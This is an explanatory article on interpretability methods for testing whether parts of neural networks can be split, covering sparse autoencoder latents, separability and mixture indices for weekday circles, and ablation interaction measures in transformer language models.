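# Testing whether a neural representation or computation can be split into parts

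## What does it mean to say that part of a neural network cannot be split?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. A network's internal state is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, too many to understand at once, so researchers usually try to rewrite the state, or the computation that produced it, as a combination of simpler pieces that they can study one at a time. When they fail to split a piece further, the piece may really be a unit, or they may have looked for the wrong kind of part. Researchers have proposed several tests to distinguish these cases.

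### The parts of a language model

Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the token that comes next. For every token it holds a vector of numbers, and the vector at a given layer is its *activation* there. Each layer reads the vector and adds something to it, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. One half of the layer, attention, brings in information from other tokens. The other half, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, transforms the vector at each token separately. If h₀ is the starting vector and u₁, u₂ and so on are the layers' additions, then after layer L

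h_L = h₀ + u₁ + u₂ + … + u_L.

Researchers call this running sum the *residual stream*. Although it is a sum of separate terms, the terms are not independent. Layer 2 computes u₂ from a vector that includes u₁, so deleting u₁ also changes u₂.

A whole layer does too many things to serve as a simple part, and many single neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for *features* instead. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents along one direction of the activation space or within a subspace of several dimensions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that the word can also mean neurons, directions or circuit components, and attributes the ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. Many researchers expect features to be directions. Under the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis,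 an activation is approximately a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly that feature is present. Under the weak form, this is true of only some features, and Barez and colleagues think the evidence supports the weak form.

The standard tool for finding such directions is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry, called a *latent*, has a fixed direction and a level of activity that changes with the input and is usually zero. Some latents are active much more often than the method's designers hoped. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) calls a latent *dense* if it is active on more than 10% of tokens, and most people use the same threshold.

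Researchers test whether a part matters with an *ablation*, which replaces the part's activation with zero, an average, or a value from another input. They usually measure the damage with the *loss*, the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss is better. If the loss does not change, either the part had no effect on those inputs or something else in the network compensated for its removal.

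### Frequency, dimension and divisibility

How often a variable is active, how many dimensions it takes up, and whether it can be divided are separate properties. So a latent that fires on half of all tokens is not necessarily a mixture that the SAE failed to split. A few examples show how the three properties vary separately.

| What the network tracks | How often active | Dimensions | Does it divide? |
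|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the start of the sentence | almost always | one | nothing to divide: a single quantity |
| Latitude and longitude of a place | rarely | two | yes, into two independent numbers |
| Breed of dog | rarely | several | yes, into alternatives that never occur together |
| Day of the week | rarely | two | not into independent numbers or alternatives |
| "In French" and "a contract", both true | rarely | one | not into a sum of one term per fact |
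| The scale that normalisation applies | always | one | not into a sum of one term per coordinate |

Token position is the clearest example of simple information that a model needs all the time. A model needs to know how far into a sentence it is to predict a full stop, and Sun and colleagues point out that this need is constant, so it makes sense for the model to always keep the information in one fixed direction. An SAE latent cannot go below zero, so the SAE needs two latents that point in opposite directions to cover both ends of one line. Counting latents can therefore mislead, because two frequently active latents may represent a single quantity.

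The table's latitude, dog and weekday rows come from *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024), as does the definition that much of the later argument starts from. Under this definition, a feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates produces two groups of coordinates that either vary independently or are never active together. Latitude and longitude meet the first condition, at least roughly, and a code with one direction per breed of dog meets the second. The days of the week meet neither. In GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the seven days lie in order around a circle, where each coordinate limits the values the other can take, however the axes are rotated.

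A circular representation can still be linear in one sense. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah separated two claims that earlier writing had merged: that features are one-dimensional, and that they behave linearly, meaning that they add to one another and grow in intensity by scaling. The weekday circle can satisfy the second claim without satisfying the first. Olah also asked what makes something a two-dimensional feature when one could equally describe it as two one-dimensional features that always occur together. He suggested, with little confidence, that the answer is continuity. If a model places midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is evidence for a single two-dimensional feature.

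The last row of the table describes what people worry about when they see a dense latent, which is a computation that is always on and cannot be split into a sum. Normalisation is an example. Before a layer reads the residual stream, a normalisation step rescales the whole vector to a standard size. This happens on every token, and how much it rescales any one coordinate depends on all the others. But the fact that a computation is always on is not evidence that it cannot be split into a sum.

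### What the network stores and what it computes

"Divisible" also has different meanings for representations and computations. A representation is divisible if its stored numbers fall into separate groups, say a and b. A computation is divisible if its output depends on those groups separately, for instance if it equals g(a) + h(b) for some functions g and h.

Suppose a network flags a text only when it is both in French and a contract. Let a be 1 if the text is in French and 0 if not, and let b be 1 if it is a contract and 0 if not. The network may store a and b independently of each other, along two perpendicular directions, in which case the representation splits perfectly. The flag still cannot be written as a sum g(a) + h(b), because the values of any such sum at (1,1) and (0,0) have the same total as its values at (1,0) and (0,1). For the flag, the first total is 1 and the second is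 0.

A computation can also use only part of a representation that cannot be split. For example, a later layer that only distinguishes weekends from weekdays can read one direction across the circle of days and ignore the rest. The presence of a shape in the activations also doesn't guarantee that any computation uses it. Engels and colleagues gave models sums such as "two days from Monday". GPT-2, which has the circle, got 8 of 49 right, about what guessing among seven days would give. Mistral 7B, a larger model with a similar circle, got 31 right, and the researchers could change its answers by moving the stored point to another place on the circle. They concede that their definition of reducibility is "purely statistical and not intervention based", so it cannot distinguish these two models by itself. Apollo Research's *activation space interpretability may be doomed* raises the more general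 worry that anyone who decomposes activations in isolation will tend to find features of the activations, meaning patterns in the data, instead of the features that the model's own computations use.

Storage and computation should also be kept apart because, in theory, they need different numbers of dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews results on *superposition*, the packing of more features into a layer than it has dimensions. If only a few features are active at once, storing n yes-or-no features takes a number of dimensions that grows like log n. Computing with features can take many more. Adler and Shavit proved that a network of fixed depth and precision that can be set to output any ordered list of n conjunctions needs a width that grows at least like √(n log n). Moreover, being able to decode a conjunction such as "French and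 a contract" from a layer's activations does not show that the network ever computes with it, because a suitable random MLP layer, even untrained, makes every pairwise conjunction of its inputs approximately readable, with an error that shrinks as the layer widens.

### Irreducible into what, how closely, and on which inputs?

A claim that something is *irreducible* is incomplete unless it specifies which kinds of parts are allowed, how much error is tolerated and which inputs are considered. Whether the French flag is irreducible depends on all three.

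Whether the flag can be split depends on which parts are allowed, how much error is tolerated, and which inputs are tested. If the parts must be functions of a single fact, added together, the flag is irreducible, as shown above. If a threshold is allowed after the sum, the flag is exactly max(0, a + b − 1), which a single neuron can compute. The additive rule (a + b)/2 − 1/4 is wrong by exactly 1/4 in all four cases, and no additive rule has a smaller worst error, so the flag counts as additive if errors of 0.3 are tolerated. In a test set with no French contracts, the flag is always 0 and splits trivially. Even a representative test set can hide the problem if scores are averaged. If each fact holds independently for 1% of texts, both hold for one text in 10,000, and a rule that always answers "no" is right 99.99% of the time.

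Shi and colleagues give an example about storage in which a single number can also be split. Let f₁ and f₂ be two features, each equal to 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, and let the network store only their difference, h = f₁ − f₂. The best linear readout of f₁ from h explains half of its variance, whatever p is. A readout that takes the positive part of h for f₁ and the positive part of −h for f₂ is wrong only when both features are active and cancel out. It explains a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which is 99% at p = 0.01 and 75% at p = 0.2. If at most 5% of the variance may be left unexplained, this readout can separate the two features at p = 0.01 but not at p = 0.2, and linear readouts cannot separate them at either value.

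The clearest demonstration on trained networks comes from Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*. They trained recurrent networks on 11 cognitive tasks and picked two unrelated ones: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. They then looked for two parts of the network's state, one for each task, such that ablating either part would ruin its own task and spare the other. Their score rises with damage to the intended task and falls with damage to the other. In a network whose neurons use the smooth tanh function, assigning neurons to tasks by how much their activity varied during each task gave a score of 0.00. Searching for a better assignment raised it to 0.08. Allowing the network's axes to rotate freely, so that the parts could be any two perpendicular subspaces, gave 0.37,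 and allowing general invertible linear maps gave 0.47. It is therefore correct to say that this network does not split into groups of neurons, even though it splits much better when other parts are allowed.

A more flexible map can also more easily create a separation that wasn't already there. Saha and colleagues scored their splits on held-out data and ran controls that they take to show that the structure existed beforehand. They found the same progression in image and language models, but they judged the parts in those models by which images or sentences lay close together, which is weaker evidence than ablation.

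If anything can count as a part, the question of whether a network can be split becomes trivial. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), which divides a network's weights where most other work divides its activations, gives two extreme examples. One is to call the whole model a single component. The other is to invent a separate component for every text in the training data, each built to reproduce the model's output on that text alone. The second decomposition is perfectly accurate on the training data, but it is a lookup table that contains nothing about how the model works. The definition of a part therefore has to be narrow enough that a successful split is informative.

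### Why a failed search is weak evidence

One good split proves that part of a network can be divided, but a failed attempt is evidence only about the kinds of parts that were tried, and it is only as strong as the search was thorough. Saha and colleagues' results include a small example of a search falling short. In a second network, with a different neuron function, rotations scored 0.73 and general linear maps scored 0.70. Every rotation is a linear map, so the best linear split must score at least 0.73. The fitting procedure, which optimises performance on the tasks rather than the score, did not find it.

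Barez and colleagues make a related point about refusal, a language model's tendency to decline harmful requests. Researchers have found a single direction that switches refusal on and off, but it may be only part of how the model represents refusal, because other structures that nobody has identified may also play a causal role.

We can prove indivisibility in small cases. The argument about the French flag's four values is a proof, and for a feature in a plane, Engels and colleagues can try the possible rotations and measure each one. A layer with hundreds of dimensions has too many rotations to try. When someone calls a piece of a large model irreducible, the claim is normally that a particular search for a particular kind of part found none.

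### Four families of test

Researchers have proposed tests that work on different objects. Shape tests use only activations, and check whether the cloud of points in a subspace can be rotated into independent or alternating coordinates. Joint-removal tests use the network's outputs after ablation, and compare the damage from removing two parts together with the sum of the damage from removing each alone. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that even the measured effect of a single component contains interactions with others. Causal scrubbing starts from an explicit hypothesis about how the network computes something, resamples every activation in all the ways that should make no difference if the hypothesis is true, and measures how much the loss rises. Description-length tests compare how many bits are needed to transmit the same thing at the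 same accuracy with one joint description and with separate descriptions of the parts.

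## Can the distribution of activations show that several dimensions form one feature?

Engels and colleagues developed the most detailed of the shape tests and intervened on the circles that scored well. In 2025 and 2026, other groups extended the method or re-examined the same circles, and their results limit what we can conclude from the first experiments.

### When a feature counts as reducible

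Let f be a feature with several dimensions. Every input on which the feature is active contributes one point. Inputs on which it is inactive do not count, so the sample for a weekday feature consists of weekday tokens. Now rotate the axes, shift the origin and sort the new coordinates into two groups, a and b:

Rf + c = (a, b)

Here R is a rotation matrix and c is a constant vector. The feature is reducible if, for some choice of R and c, the distribution of the points takes either of these forms:

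- separable: p(a, b) = p(a) · p(b)
- mixture: p(a, b) = w · q(a) · δ(b) + (1 − w) · r(a, b), with 0 < w < 1

"Separable" means that a and b are statistically independent. In a mixture, a share w of the points has b exactly zero, written δ(b), and the rest lie elsewhere, with distribution r. The independence condition keeps latitude and longitude from being classed as one feature, which would happen in a test based on co-occurrence alone because they occur together with almost every place name. The mixture condition covers clouds in which many points lie on a line, because the line is then probably a simpler feature in its own right.

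Taken literally, the mixture formula is too sensitive to small changes in the data. If the seven weekdays sat at seven exact points, a line through any one of them would hold a seventh of the probability, which satisfies the formula with w = 1/7. But real text blurs the points, and even a slight blur leaves no probability on any exact line, so hardly any feature satisfies the formula. Engels and colleagues therefore replaced the yes-or-no definition with measures of how nearly a feature meets each condition.

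### The two indices

The *separability index* is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations:

S(f) = min I(a; b), where I(a; b) = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing a saves in describing b. It is zero if the two are independent, so a low index means that some rotation nearly splits the feature. A rotation in a plane is specified by one angle, and Engels and colleagues try 1,000 angles. They centre the cloud, rescale it to a standard size, lay a grid of 40 by 40 cells over it and turn the counts in the cells into probabilities.

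The mutual information estimate depends on the width of the grid cells. The coordinates of a perfectly thin, continuous circle have infinite mutual information, and the estimate is finite only because the cells have nonzero width. Small samples also cause error because they leave some cells empty by chance, which looks like dependence. Even a cloud of points with independent coordinates therefore scores somewhat above zero.

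The *mixture index* is

M_ε(f) = max over v and c of P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] )

The equation v·f + c = 0 describes a line in the plane, or a hyperplane in more dimensions. The index is the largest share of the points that fit in a thin band around one such line, and a high value means that the feature is close to a mixture. ε sets the width of the band relative to the typical distance of the points from the line, and the researchers set it to 0.1. They search for the best band with gradient descent, which adjusts v and c in small steps. The number of points in a band with sharp edges changes in jumps, so it gives no useful gradient. The researchers therefore start with blurred edges, sharpen them over 10,000 steps and count the points in the final, sharp band.

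### An ideal week, by hand

Put seven equally likely points at equal distances around a circle, one for each day. At most angles of the axes, all seven have different values of a, so a alone identifies the day and therefore fixes b. The mutual information is then log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81 bits. It falls only when points share a coordinate. If the a-axis runs through one of the points, the other six form three mirror-image pairs, and both members of a pair have the same a. The coordinate a now takes four values, with probabilities 1/7, 2/7, 2/7 and 2/7, while b still takes seven. Since b determines a, the mutual information equals the entropy of a:

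(1/7) log₂ 7 + 3 · (2/7) log₂ (7/2) ≈ 0.40 + 1.55 = 1.95 bits

No angle gives a lower value. Lines joining two of the points run in seven directions, 180/7 ≈ 25.7 degrees apart. Because 90 is not a multiple of that spacing, the points cannot pair up on both axes at once. The separability index of the ideal week is therefore 1.95 bits.

A line meets a circle at most twice, so it can pass through at most 2 of the 7 points, or 29%. A band with ε = 0.1 is too thin to include a third point, so the mixture index is also 29%. At ε = 0.18 the band would include a third point, and the index would rise to 43%.

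A Gaussian cloud, the bell-shaped distribution in several dimensions, can always be rotated so that its coordinates are independent, so its separability index is 0. This makes it reducible even though it is nothing like a mixture (the best band at ε = 0.1 holds only about 8% of its points), because either condition is enough. A *one-hot code*, which gives each alternative its own axis and sets exactly one coordinate to 1, is reducible because it is a mixture. If a network coded the seven days this way, the hyperplane on which Monday's coordinate is zero would contain the other six days, for a mixture index of 86%.

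The same arithmetic for other numbers of points gives some odd results.

| Equally spaced points on a circle | Smallest mutual information | Largest share on one line |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.92 bits | 2 of 3 |
| 4 | 0 bits | 2 of 4 |
| 7 (days) | 1.95 bits | 2 of 7 |
| 12 (months) | 1.58 bits | 2 of 12 |

The indices evidently do not measure how circular a set of points is. Three points evenly spaced around a circle form the same triangle as a one-hot code for three alternatives, so no test of shape could distinguish the two. Four points form a square. When its corners are at (±1, ±1), they match the outcomes of two independent coin flips, so four evenly spaced seasons would count as perfectly separable. Twelve months score lower than seven days because, at some angles, the points line up in pairs along both axes at once.

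The indices also have no natural cut-off. In their checks on artificial data, Engels and colleagues called a cloud with 17.8% of its points in the best band unlikely to be a mixture, and a cloud with 25.9% likely to be one. By that standard, the ideal week, at 29%, would be wrongly classed as a likely mixture. The indices can still rank candidates against one another, which is how the paper mostly uses them.

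### Which inputs, and which parts

The scores can change with the sample of texts even when the network stays the same. If the texts mention only Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, the mixture index rises from 2/7 to 2/3, because two of the three remaining points always lie on one line. Missing combinations can also make two separate features look like one. If a model stores a country and its language independently, but the sample contains only French texts about France and German texts about Germany, the two coordinates change together in every example. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) face the same problem in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, a mathematical account of how dictionaries recover features. Two features that occur on exactly the same inputs in the data cannot be separated, so the proofs have to assume that each feature sometimes appears without the other.

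The result also depends on which parts are allowed. The definition allows only perpendicular coordinates, but an SAE can also use directions that are not perpendicular. With seven latents, each pointing from the centre of the circle to one day, it can reproduce every point exactly using a single active latent. So the ideal week is irreducible into perpendicular coordinates, yet it splits without error into seven directions, with only one active at a time. Neither index helps to choose between these descriptions. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) proposes dictionaries built from blocks of directions for such cases, though Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) found in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* that blocks still divide some known shapes in two.

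The separability index does not apply to a one-dimensional feature, because the feature has no second coordinate to separate. This limitation matters for latents that are almost always active.

### The search for circles in GPT-2

A layer has far too many planes to score them all, so Engels and colleagues used SAEs to find promising ones. When an SAE with enough latents learns to reproduce a circle, the latents' directions are spread around the circle, and neighbouring directions are similar. Latents that belong to one multidimensional feature should therefore form a cluster.

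They took an SAE with about 25,000 latents, trained on layer 7 of GPT-2, and grouped the latents into 1,000 clusters by the angles between their directions. For each cluster, they rebuilt the activations from that cluster's latents alone, leaving out tokens on which none of them was active. They computed the principal components of the rebuilt points, which are perpendicular axes ordered by how much the points vary along them. The first component usually tracked the intensity of the feature, and the circles appeared most clearly in components two and three. To avoid choosing a plane by eye, they scored the planes of components 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–5, averaged each index over the planes, and ranked the clusters by S · (1 − M).

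The circles for days, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 clusters, which is a good result for a score that uses no information about what the tokens mean. But the researchers had already found the three circles by looking through about 500 clusters, so the test was not blind, and the ranks mainly show that the indices match what people pick out by eye. The ranks also depend on how one combines the indices. When the researchers sorted the clusters by each index separately and took the better of each cluster's two positions, the days came 8th and the years 12th, but the months dropped to 105th.

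The other clusters near the top are harder to interpret. Eight of them outrank the weekdays, and Engels and colleagues were unsure whether some high-scoring clusters were features they had failed to understand. Estimating the score's false-positive rate requires clusters known to contain no joint feature. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which looks for triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents among clusters of latents, includes such null clusters. It also explains that a false positive can arise when several latents cover different regions of a subspace and give it a convincing shape, although position within the shape carries no extra information. It mainly checks whether that position predicts anything that the best single latent does not.

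In Mistral 7B, the team searched about 2,000 of roughly 2,700 clusters and again found days and months, but no other clearly irreducible feature. Such features may be rare, or most of them may have more than two dimensions, so that a search through planes misses them.

Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, searched for subspaces that can have more than two dimensions. Their method looks for one rotation of the whole activation space that sorts its coordinates into groups which depend on one another as little as possible. Mutual information, which measures this dependence, is hard to estimate in many dimensions, so the training instead shortens the distance from each point to its nearest neighbour, measured using only the coordinates in each group. This works because a group that mixes unrelated features scatters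 its points more widely. If two groups still share a lot of information, the procedure merges them. Huang and Hahn think the resulting subspaces correspond closely to what Engels and colleagues call irreducible features. They tested the method on a toy network that had to store two sets of 20 features in 12 dimensions, with at most one feature from each set active at a time, and it recovered the two six-dimensional subspaces almost perfectly.

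They also intervened on GPT-2, using pairs of prompts that differed in one known respect. They swapped the contents of one subspace at a time and measured how unequally the effects were distributed across subspaces. On their scale, 0 means that all subspaces had the same effect, and values near 1 mean that one subspace had nearly all of it. The learned subspaces averaged 0.71 over five tests, against 0.56 for the best of five baselines and 0.21 for a random rotation. So the statistical boundaries between subspaces roughly match boundaries in what the model uses. The swaps don't test whether a subspace could be divided further, because each one replaced the subspace's entire contents.

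### Moving a day around the circle

Engels and colleagues intervened on models doing the weekday sums and similar ones for months, such as "four months from January". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, slightly fewer than Mistral 7B. It answered 143 of the 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral answered 125. GPT-2 got only 10 of the month questions right, despite its circles, so the experiments used the two larger models.

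The researchers took the activations at the token that names the starting day and reduced them to their first five principal components. They then fitted a linear map from those five numbers to a plane, placing the seven days as close as possible to seven equally spaced points on a circle. To turn Monday into Thursday, they wrote Thursday's point on the circle into that plane and replaced everything else in the activation with its average over all the prompts. After this, only the two coordinates in the plane distinguish one starting day from another at that token.

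They measured the effect using the model's *logits*, the raw scores from which it computes the probabilities of possible next tokens. They subtracted the logit of the answer that would be correct for the new day from the logit of the original correct answer, so a more negative result means a more successful intervention. They ran 294 interventions for weekdays and 1,584 for months, including some on questions that the model answers wrongly without intervention.

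In the early layers, setting the two coordinates in the plane worked almost as well as replacing the layer's whole activation with the one from a question about the new day. It usually worked better than replacing all five principal components and leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. This suggests that directions outside the five components also carry information about the old day, which then conflicts with the new one. The effect fades from about layer 15, because by then the model has copied the day to the last token of the prompt.

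Because the plane was fitted to labelled examples, the fitting itself might have created the circle. To check this, the team repeated the experiment with the plane that the SAE search had found in layer 8 of Mistral, fitting only the circle inside it. In that layer, the SAE plane was slightly less effective than a plane fitted directly to the task, with an average logit difference of −2.01 compared with −2.58. When both planes were used in layer 6, the SAE plane was much more effective, with −2.32 compared with 0.03.

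These experiments show that the plane's two coordinates carry enough information about the starting day for the model to produce the corresponding answer. They do not show what the model does with those coordinates or whether it needs both at once.

### Does the model calculate on the circle?

The model might add days by rotating the point around the circle. Small networks trained only on clock-style arithmetic work in a similar way. Engels and colleagues found a circle representing the answer in Mistral's late layers and thought larger models might also use rotation.

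In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B uses a different method. When asked for the month six months after August, the model adds six and eight to get fourteen, then converts fourteen into February. As before, the model represents the starting month on a circle at that month's token. But it combines the month and offset at the last token, in layer 18, and no reliable circle for the answer appears at that token until layers 22 to 25.

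Moving the intermediate result to another prompt gives more direct evidence. When the researchers transplanted the relevant subspace from a month question into an ordinary addition problem, the model printed the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never printed a month. Sums of 15 and 3 both correspond to March, but they produced different numbers after the transplant, so the model has not yet reduced the sum modulo 12 at that stage.

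This calculation also involves circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers, rather than 7 or 12. Most of the calculation depends on 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that MLP left it at 86%. The 28 neurons form separate clusters, one for each period, and the model uses the same neurons for numbers, hours, weekdays and months. On the calendar and clock questions, about 17 of them receive the starting value through one set of weights and the offset through another, then multiply the two.

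These findings are consistent with the earlier interventions, which changed where the calculation starts. A position on the circle can identify the starting day even if the model never moves along the circle. But the findings do mean that, at least in this model, a feature with an irreducible shape need not be the unit of computation.

### What lies between Monday and Tuesday?

Olah suggested continuity as a criterion for a single two-dimensional feature, which can be tested on the weekday circle. Engels and colleagues found a hint of this in Mistral, where "very early on Tuesday" shifts the point towards Monday and "very late" shifts it towards Wednesday.

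Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) reported stronger evidence in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They took the average layer 28 activations of Llama 3.1 8B for each of the seven possible answers, the days of the week, and fitted a smooth closed curve through them. When they moved the activation along this curve in small steps, the model's probabilities shifted steadily from each day to the next. When they moved it in a straight line through the inside of the curve, the probabilities jumped between days that are not neighbours.

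Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated the steering in the same model but started at layer 2, before most of the model's computation. Equal steps along the curve then barely changed the output near each day but changed it a lot between days. The researchers also measured how strongly layer 28 responds to small changes at layer 2. The response was weakest in seven regions, one for each day, which stretched inwards and outwards from the circle like spokes. Layer 28 is so close to the output that later layers have little opportunity to pull a steered point towards the nearest day, which would explain why Wurgaft and colleagues saw a smooth change when they steered there.

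The time of day is stored mostly off the circle. Across 22 clock times, the largest shift around the circle was 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size to those from clock times. Gupta and colleagues then used prompts that end just before an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving Wednesday halfway to a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, but an equally large push along the part of the late–early direction that lies off the circle changed it by one to two hours.

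They also looked for ordinary text that lands between the days. Activations for the same day scattered widely, mostly because the preceding words shift all seven days together, and this made many texts appear to land between days. To remove the shift, the researchers replaced the day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven versions. The points then collapsed into seven clusters. In the original SAE search, however, the word "weekend" landed between Saturday and Sunday in Mistral. The later study would not have found this because it used only texts that end in the name of a day.

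Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that low sensitivity is not a fully established sign that a state is natural to the model. Part of the pattern also comes from the output scores for the day names. But the time-of-day experiment doesn't rely on sensitivity, and it removes the main evidence that the weekday circle represents continuous time.

The circle may still be a single variable with seven values, and the hand calculation above assumed only that much.

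The same study found that the feature can be divided into an angle and a radius. In prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activation stayed near one day's spoke and moved inwards, rather than along the arc between the two days. At an even split, its distance from the centre was 21–27% smaller than in prompts that named one day with certainty. The angle therefore tracks which day it is, and the radius tracks how definitely the text indicates that day. Angle and radius are a reasonable pair of parts, but the definition excludes them because no rotation of straight axes can produce them.

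### Can the two coordinates act separately?

Engels and colleagues ran another experiment that seems relevant to whether the plane works as a unit. In layer 5 of Mistral, they placed the point at positions on a grid from the circle's centre out to twice its radius, rather than only on the circle, and recorded which day got the highest logit. The day depended mainly on the point's angle. Since an angle depends on both coordinates, this looks like evidence that the model has to use them together.

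It is weaker evidence than it looks. Let x and y be the two coordinates, fix the number of days to be added, and let θₖ be the angle at which answer k is correct. Suppose the model computes the logit of each answer as

x cos θₖ + y sin θₖ

This equals r cos(θ − θₖ), where r and θ are the radius and angle of the point. At every radius above zero, the answer whose angle is nearest to θ has the largest logit, so the grid would show exactly the wedge-shaped regions expected from an angle. Yet each logit is the sum of a term that depends only on x and a term that depends only on y, so the computation splits perfectly even though the points have a separability index of 1.95 bits.

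In the real model, the path from layer 2 to layer 28 is not linear, because a linear function would be equally sensitive everywhere and could not produce the seven quiet regions. But the path could still be a sum of one curved function of x and one curved function of y, which would also be divisible. The grid experiment cannot exclude this because it recorded only the winning day. Testing it would require changing x alone, then y alone, then both, and comparing the changes in the logits, which Engels and colleagues did not do.

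They give a definition along these lines in an appendix. It starts from a subspace in which swapping activations between two prompts always swaps their answers. The subspace is reducible if it can be split into two perpendicular parts whose outputs, computed separately and added, give the same answer as both parts together. The additive model above is reducible under this definition but not under the statistical one. They preferred the statistical definition because the other requires a particular set of prompts and a particular task, so it can't be used for an unsupervised search through a dictionary.

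## What does it show when removing two parts together differs from removing each alone?

The work on the weekday circle lacks an experiment that changes x alone, then y alone, then both. That experiment is one case of a general test that works for any two parts of a network, such as attention heads, MLPs or SAE latents. Researchers usually run the test with ablations. If removing both parts does as much damage as the two separate removals added together, the parts contribute separately, at least on those inputs. If it does more or less damage, the parts interact. Trained language models contain many interactions, some of them large. It is hard to work out what causes an interaction, because an indivisible computation is only one of several possibilities.

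### Interactions between two parts and among many

Let Y be a score for the network's output, such as the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. The effect of removing part A, written E(A), is the score of the intact network minus its score after the ablation of A. The interaction of A and B is

I(A, B) = E(A, B) − E(A) − E(B)

where E(A, B) is the effect of removing both. Its sign depends on how the network combines the parts. In the following examples, each part is 1 normally and 0 after ablation.

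| Output | E(A) | E(B) | E(A, B) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A + B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 if at least one part is on | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| 1 only if both parts are on | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The French contract flag belongs in the last row. It needs both of its inputs, so removing either one already destroys the whole output. Removing both therefore does less damage than the two separate removals added together, which makes the interaction negative. Joint removal typically does extra damage when the parts are spare copies, because each can make up for the loss of the other.

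Any output of the form g(a) + h(b) has an interaction of exactly zero, so a nonzero interaction proves that the output is not such a sum. The output may still not be such a sum when the measured interaction is zero, because the parts may interact at other values of a and b, or positive and negative interactions can cancel in an average over many prompts.

Three parts also have an interaction of their own, which is whatever the single effects and the pairs leave unexplained:

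I(A, B, C) = E(A, B, C) − E(A, B) − E(A, C) − E(B, C) + E(A) + E(B) + E(C)

Mathematicians call this pattern of alternating signs inclusion-exclusion, and it extends to sets of any size. The effect of removing a set equals the sum of its members' individual effects and the interactions of every subset of two or more members. A set of 26 parts has about 67 million such subsets, too many to measure in practice.

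*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much removing a chosen set of parts changes the effect of removing one further part. This change equals the sum of every interaction that includes the further part and at least one member of the set. The method takes two measurements for each further part tested, instead of one for every subset, but large interactions of opposite sign can cancel in the sum.

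### One component and the rest of the model

Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that ablating even a single component involves an interaction. Their main example is indirect object identification, a task in which GPT-2 small (12 layers, 144 attention heads) reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". The score is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". They ablate components by *activation patching*, which replaces a component's activation with its value on another prompt. Here that prompt is the same sentence with three unrelated names, so no name occurs twice.

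Four runs are possible for each head. The head's output can come from the original prompt or the changed one, and so can everything that reaches the later layers without passing through the head. Write Y(rest, head) for the score, with 1 for the original prompt and 0 for the changed one. Then

- patching effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0)
- pure effect = Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)
- interaction = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 1) + Y(0, 0)

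The patching effect is therefore the pure effect plus the interaction. Researchers usually report it as the head's own contribution, but it also depends on what the rest of the model is doing. This interaction has the opposite sign to I(A, B) because it is based on what the head and the rest of the model add by being present together, while I(A, B) is based on what is lost when both parts are removed. The interaction is negative for a head with a spare copy elsewhere in the model.

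The separate terms differ a great deal for some heads. "L9H9" means head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero.

| Head | What it does | Pure effect | Interaction | Patching effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | copies the right name to the output | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| L9H6 | copies the right name to the output | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| L5H5 | helps to detect the repeated name | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
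| L10H7 | writes against the right name | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

L9H9 ranks first of the 144 heads by pure effect but 12th by patching effect, because the rest of the model makes up for most of its absence. Patching even makes L9H6 look harmful. L5H5 has almost no pure effect because its output is only useful to later heads that are responding to a repeated name, and the changed prompt has no repeated name. These effects are averages over 1,000 pairs of prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads in the known circuit for this task, the standard deviation of the pure effect across prompts is larger than the average effect.

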